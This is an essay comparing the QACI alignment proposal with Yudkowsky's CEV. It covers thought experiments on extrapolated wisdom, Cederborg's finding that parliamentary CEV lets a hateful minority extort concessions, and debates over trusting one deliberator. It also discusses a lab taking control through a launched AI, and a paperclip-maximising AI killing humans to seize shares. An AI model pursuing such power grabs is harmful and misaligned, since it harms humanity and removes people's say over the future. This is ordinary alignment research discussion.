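"Coherent extrapolated dreaming" argues that we lack a theory of what makes a person become wiser. It criticizes Yudkowsky's CEV, but its four thought experiments are also a good test of QACI.

The first example is about a robot vacuum cleaner that gets a floor plan of the whole Earth and a better planning algorithm. It can now sweep many more floors but never gains a broader view of whether sweeping matters. Similarly, someone who has spent their life conforming to local conventions might use extra knowledge only to conform more closely. The next question is why an AI should act on an extrapolated person's desires and not on their dreams. Another example is extrapolating a crude model of someone's tweets, which records only how often one word follows another. In the last example, designers who believe in astrology build a simulated world in which it works,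 so the person who grows wise there learns to believe in it too.

QACI handles the dreams, the tweets and the astrologers fairly well. The AI reads a document that the person wrote on purpose and marked as final, which is a better guide to what they endorse than a dream. The mathematics refers to the person's real answer, so a crude model of them would be a bad estimate that the AI would have reason to improve. The week takes place in the AI's best account of the real world, which the designers don't have to adjust to fit their own beliefs. However, they do build in the belief that the universe works like a computer program. The essay mentions a very similar belief, that the world has a state that changes according to laws, as the kind of assumption that designers might hold too deeply to notice.

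The vacuum cleaner objection is harder to answer. Nothing in QACI makes a conformist wise, and after a thousand weeks of notes he might only have a more refined account of good manners. Leake would choose a different deliberator, but then the designers have to recognise who would grow wiser. The essay warns that every attempt to borrow wisdom from the future seems to need some wisdom now. A more recent post, *Vladimir Putin’s CEV is probably not that bad*, disputes the idea that a dictator would reflect so badly that a random mammal's extrapolated values would be better, but its writer has no "confident model" of when someone's moral extrapolation will turn out well. Without such a model, designers would have to judge candidates by how they have changed their minds so far, over a few decades and with other people around to correct them.

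## Whose values the deliberation would serve

QACI would need a deliberator who can grow wiser and who wants everybody's values satisfied. Leake argued in a 2024 comment that, with such a person, nobody else has to agree on anything beforehand. In the same comment, she wrote that QACI and its successor ESP "only work for doing CEV of a single person or small group".

She was replying to *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* (2024), by Thomas Cederborg and Chi. An alignment target is the goal that developers try to give a powerful, independent AI, and CEV is one example. Cederborg and Chi argue that almost nobody studies what would happen if developers succeeded in giving an AI its intended target. They think a target that sounds kind could lead to an outcome worse than extinction.

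### Agreement as the deliberator's job

Yudkowsky's CEV can do little if people's extrapolated wants rarely agree. Leake's version can start without agreement, because the deliberator's work includes finding a fair arrangement for people who disagree.

The deliberator also has to decide who "everyone" is. Leake's comment leaves this open with the phrase "all of humanity/moral-patients/whatever". A moral patient is a being whose interests matter for its own sake, which could include animals and some future AIs. The choice matters a lot because several chickens are alive for every person. Yudkowsky gives a direct say only to living humans, while Leake's deliberator could give chickens one too or leave them out.

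One problem with Leake's argument is that anyone about to take power could use it. A laboratory could say that if sharing control is right, it will learn this by extrapolating its own values, and will share control then. But taking control may itself be wrong, and finding this out afterwards doesn't undo it. Outsiders would also lose their bargaining power. Before the launch, they can refuse to cooperate unless the laboratory includes them, but afterwards their share of the future depends entirely on the deliberator's goodwill.

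### People who want others to suffer

Goodwill towards everyone is harder to put into practice when some people's values include hurting others. Cederborg found in 2023 that one version of CEV, parliamentary CEV, handles such people disastrously. In this version, each person has a delegate who represents what that person would want on reflection, and the delegates bargain and vote over what the AI should do. They have to bargain as if the AI would settle the vote by drawing one ballot at random, although it wouldn't, and this gives minorities some bargaining power. Cederborg and Chi point out that under ordinary majority rule, a 51 percent majority that barely cared could have the other 49 percent hurt as much as possible.

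But the imaginary lottery also gives power to anyone whose victory would be terrible for everybody else. In a note added to Arbital's article in 2023, Yudkowsky accepted the criticism and gave an example, in which 1 percent of people want to create a hell for all the others. Suppose the others value a good future at 1, an empty one at 0 and hell at −100. If the delegates make no deal, the others expect

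0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than nothing, so they would do better to let the 1 percent use all the resources in the universe in return for not creating hell. If hell were worth −1,000, their expected value would be −9.01, so they would even accept a guaranteed punishment worth −9. The 1 percent would agree if they preferred a guaranteed, milder punishment to a 1 percent chance of the full one.

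Cederborg's fanatics aren't bluffing, because they sincerely believe that heretics deserve to suffer, and the worse the suffering they want, the more the others will concede. Someone who only wanted a larger share of the galaxies could get it the same way, if he really would prefer to see everyone else punished.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed the parliament in 2009 for one person who is unsure which ethical theory is right. Ethical theories rarely require that other theories suffer, so the flaw did no harm there. It became dangerous when Arbital's article adapted the idea to billions of people. Cederborg writes in *A short summary of what I have been posting about on LessWrong* that the flaw went unnoticed for more than a decade, apparently counting from Bostrom's proposal, since the Arbital version dates from 2016. Yudkowsky concluded that anyone who can't reliably see the problem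 isn't smart enough to implement CEV, "potentially including Eliezer".

A single deliberator avoids the bargaining, because there are no delegates and no imaginary lottery. The fanatics get only what the deliberator chooses to give them. This is an advantage of Leake's plan, but the deliberator still needs a rule for combining everyone's values and could choose a bad one. Thoughtful people missed the flaw in parliamentary CEV for years before an outsider found it. In QACI, the same person reads the notes every week and may keep missing the same problem for a thousand years unless they bring in someone else.

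A small group could be worse than one person if its members bargained in this way. With five members, each has a 20 percent chance of winning the imaginary lottery. The other four would prefer an empty future to no deal if one member's victory was worth less than −4 to them. When the hateful minority was 1 percent of humanity, that threshold was −99. The designers would have a better chance of keeping such a person out of a group of five, but one mistake would do more harm.

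Another of Cederborg's examples suggests how easily they could make that mistake. Todd and Jeff both campaign for animals. Todd opposes suffering of every kind. Jeff believes he does too, but he really wants other people to have the right morality. As long as he can tell himself that meat-eaters are just misinformed, nobody can tell him apart from Todd. If he learned that most of them would still eat meat after hearing all the facts and thinking it over, he would want them punished. He could learn this through the deliberation, when he would already be writing the AI's goal.

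Cederborg's remedy is to give each person influence over which preferences about them the AI adopts. One version would count a preference about Steve only if it expresses concern for his well-being, or if Steve would approve of counting it. The AI would then ignore Fred's wish to kill him. A good deliberator could adopt this rule, but Cederborg wants the design to guarantee it. His condition covers only the people from whom the AI derives its goal, and in QACI that might be one person. If so, the design would meet the condition automatically without guaranteeing Steve any influence.

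Cederborg evidently replied to Leake's comment in the same 2024 thread, but didn't say whether a single deliberator would solve the problem. He granted that designing targets could teach people to notice flaws in other people's targets, but said this couldn't replace a project devoted to finding them. Orthogonal's published work seemed to him mostly about how to hit a target. If that work succeeded, he thought, developers could use its methods to hit almost any target, provided they could find individuals who wanted it.

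### Idealists with power

The deliberator might also start out with good values and lose them. Leake and Wei Dai argued about this in early 2024, in a discussion of whether AIs should get a say in CEV alongside humans. Wei Dai gave two reasons for programmers to include all of humanity from the start. The first was that other people won't trust a small group to reflect well and then share its power, so a group that plans to keep control invites conflict. The second was that the programmers shouldn't trust themselves, because individuals and small groups who try to solve morality alone tend to become wildly overconfident or get stuck. He thought humanity as a whole was arguably the only group known to be capable of sustained philosophical progress.

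A commenter on *The case for more Alignment Target Analysis (ATA)* suggested that people who felt a proposed goal neglected their values might sabotage the project or rush to launch their own AI first. This could make everyone less safe, even if the deliberator was a very good person.

Leake replied to Wei Dai that the deliberator can defer to other people. Wei Dai doubted that the deliberator would still want to, since many apparent idealists in history refused to give up power once they had it. He added that even a deliberator who consulted others might keep a much higher status than them, which could hold back moral progress. He argued that if the programmers are pretty sure they would defer to others later, they may as well do it beforehand and avoid the distrust.

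Leake wondered how many of those idealists had only been pretending. For the sincere ones, she answered that a deliberator can use the process to recover the values they began with, and that only one person or group has to succeed at this.

QACI's weekly restart protects the deliberator against slow corruption, but Wei Dai has another objection that doesn't depend on gradual change. In the 2024 discussion that included the churchgoer example, he suggested that a person's values may depend on their situation. The Wei Dai who lives in a normal society might want different things from "me-given-keys-to-the-universe", and shouldn't necessarily trust him, so he wasn't comfortable with an AI that maximised even his own CEV. One of Leake's outlines of QACI begins by finding "a competent honourable human" and gives Wei Dai as an example, though she was rewording somebody else's description and may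 have taken the name from it.

In QACI, the deliberator opens a file that asks them to score actions, which tells them that their answer may decide the future. Any change that comes from knowing this would happen in the first hour of every round. Leake wants the deliberator to recover the values they held just before the process began, but they would be judging whether they had done so when they already knew they had this power.

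Wei Dai cited Mao Zedong and Sam Bankman-Fried as warnings about choosing somebody who seems well-meaning. His opponent thought that alignment researchers would most likely do the deliberating, and that most of them have generous values towards everyone, since they wouldn't have chosen the work otherwise. Wei Dai answered that people could have said the same of Bankman-Fried before the disaster. He also thought that the young, idealistic Mao shouldn't have trusted his future self.

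This makes it less reassuring that only one good person is needed, since good candidates can be plentiful but still hard to tell from bad ones. Suppose 95 percent of the candidates would use the power well. A vetting process accepts 90 percent of them, but also half of those who would abuse it, because they seem sincere and may well be sincere at the time. The chance of choosing an abuser falls only from 5 percent to about 2.8 percent.

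Wei Dai asked Leake how she would convince a sceptic that a given person would do well as the deliberator. The sceptic would need to know that the person's values were already highly altruistic and that reflection wouldn't corrupt them. Dai thought both were hard to know, and perhaps even harder to prove to people who already distrusted the group. Leake thinks finding the right person is a much smaller problem than designing the AI's goal from scratch. She may be right, but her solution also has to satisfy people who have never met that person.

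### A process that people could trust

Wei Dai would rather have the AI take its values from a social process than from one person's reflection. He wants people to learn more about how philosophical reasoning works and develop better rules for discussion, then design a process that most people could justifiably trust to reach moral truth, or at least values that represent humanity. The trust has to be justified because a popular process can still fail, just as parliamentary CEV looked fair before someone worked out what it would do.

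He doesn't claim to know what this process would look like. Replying to someone else in the early 2024 discussion, he listed questions to settle first, such as whether the people in the process should compete, how social status should work among them, and whether complete safety would make them lose motivation. Past moral progress may have depended on rivalry, or on people wanting a certain kind of admiration. QACI's deliberator has no rivals and nobody to impress, which would protect them from some bad influences but might also remove whatever made people improve in the past.

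Leake can answer that QACI doesn't exclude such a process. As she describes it, each round can start any other kind of long reflection instead of another round, so the deliberator could design Wei Dai's process and hand the deliberation over to it. The process would then have all the time it needed, but one person would still have chosen it, and everybody else would have to trust that choice.

The disagreement is partly about how much time there is. Leake expects AI to kill everyone soon, and a process that most of the world trusts could take generations to build. Wei Dai would prefer to stop AI development and use voluntary, subsidised embryo selection to raise human intelligence for a few generations, then let the smarter people decide what to do. There is little reason to risk relying on one deliberator if the world can wait that long. Otherwise, Dai's process may come too late, and Leake's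 plan at least needs far fewer people to cooperate.

### Fair shares for Putin and a paperclip maximiser

In the same early 2024 discussion, Leake proposed dividing the future among moral patients, including those who have died. Each one's values would count according to the influence they would have had "if things had gone more fairly", rather than the power they hold now. She imagined telling Clippy, an AI that wants only paperclips, that it could have some paperclips, but fewer than it would get by murdering or brainwashing all humans. Vladimir Putin would likewise get some of what he values for its own sake, but less than he could get by ruling Russia ruthlessly.

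For example, suppose Clippy and 99 people would each have had 1 percent of the future under fair conditions. Clippy then kills 90 people and takes their shares, which leaves it with 91 percent. Leake's weighting would still give Clippy 1 percent, so it would gain nothing from the murders. The nine survivors would get 9 percent between them, and the remaining 90 percent would go to what the dead had valued. Clippy wouldn't gain by copying itself either, because Leake says the rule should apply however much of Clippy already exists.

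Somebody still has to decide what a fair history would have looked like. Murder is an easy case, but people also gain influence through inheritance, hard work, persuasion and having many children, and they disagree about which of these are fair. The deliberator would have to settle these disagreements before determining anyone's share.

The weighting also doesn't solve Cederborg's problem, because his fanatics don't need unfairly acquired power. If they are 1 percent of the population, 1 percent may well be their fair share, and that was enough to take over the parliament. The deliberator would have to combine fair shares with something like Cederborg's rule about Steve. By Leake's standard, a small group that launched QACI without wide consent might also have taken more than its fair share of influence, even if it meant to give it all back.

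### Whether a tyrant would reflect badly

Leake's weighting would limit Putin's influence whether or not his values improved on reflection. Some people think they would improve a great deal. Wei Dai's opponent in the discussion of Mao and Bankman-Fried thought nearly everyone would probably converge on the same values. If so, the choice of deliberator would hardly matter. But the opponent admitted that the choice would be a huge problem if people didn't converge, and that the only sure way to solve it would be to become the person whose values the AI extrapolates.

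The later post defending Putin's CEV makes the weaker claim that his values on reflection would probably be less terrible than people assume. Putin could be a better choice than a random mammal and still be much worse than a carefully chosen deliberator, so the post gives designers no reason to choose carelessly.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, is far more pessimistic, and not only about tyrants. In September 2024 he wrote that he expected to dislike the result of CEV even if it worked as intended, and that its supporters had "a quite poor model of the average human". If he is right, choosing one exceptional person looks better than extrapolating everybody. But Leake's deliberator wants everybody's values satisfied, so would still have to deal with the values that worry Mowshowitz.

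Even a correct defence of Putin's CEV might not apply to QACI, because QACI builds in none of Yudkowsky's improvements to the person. Putin would open the file as he is now and could spend the whole week working out how to keep what he has.
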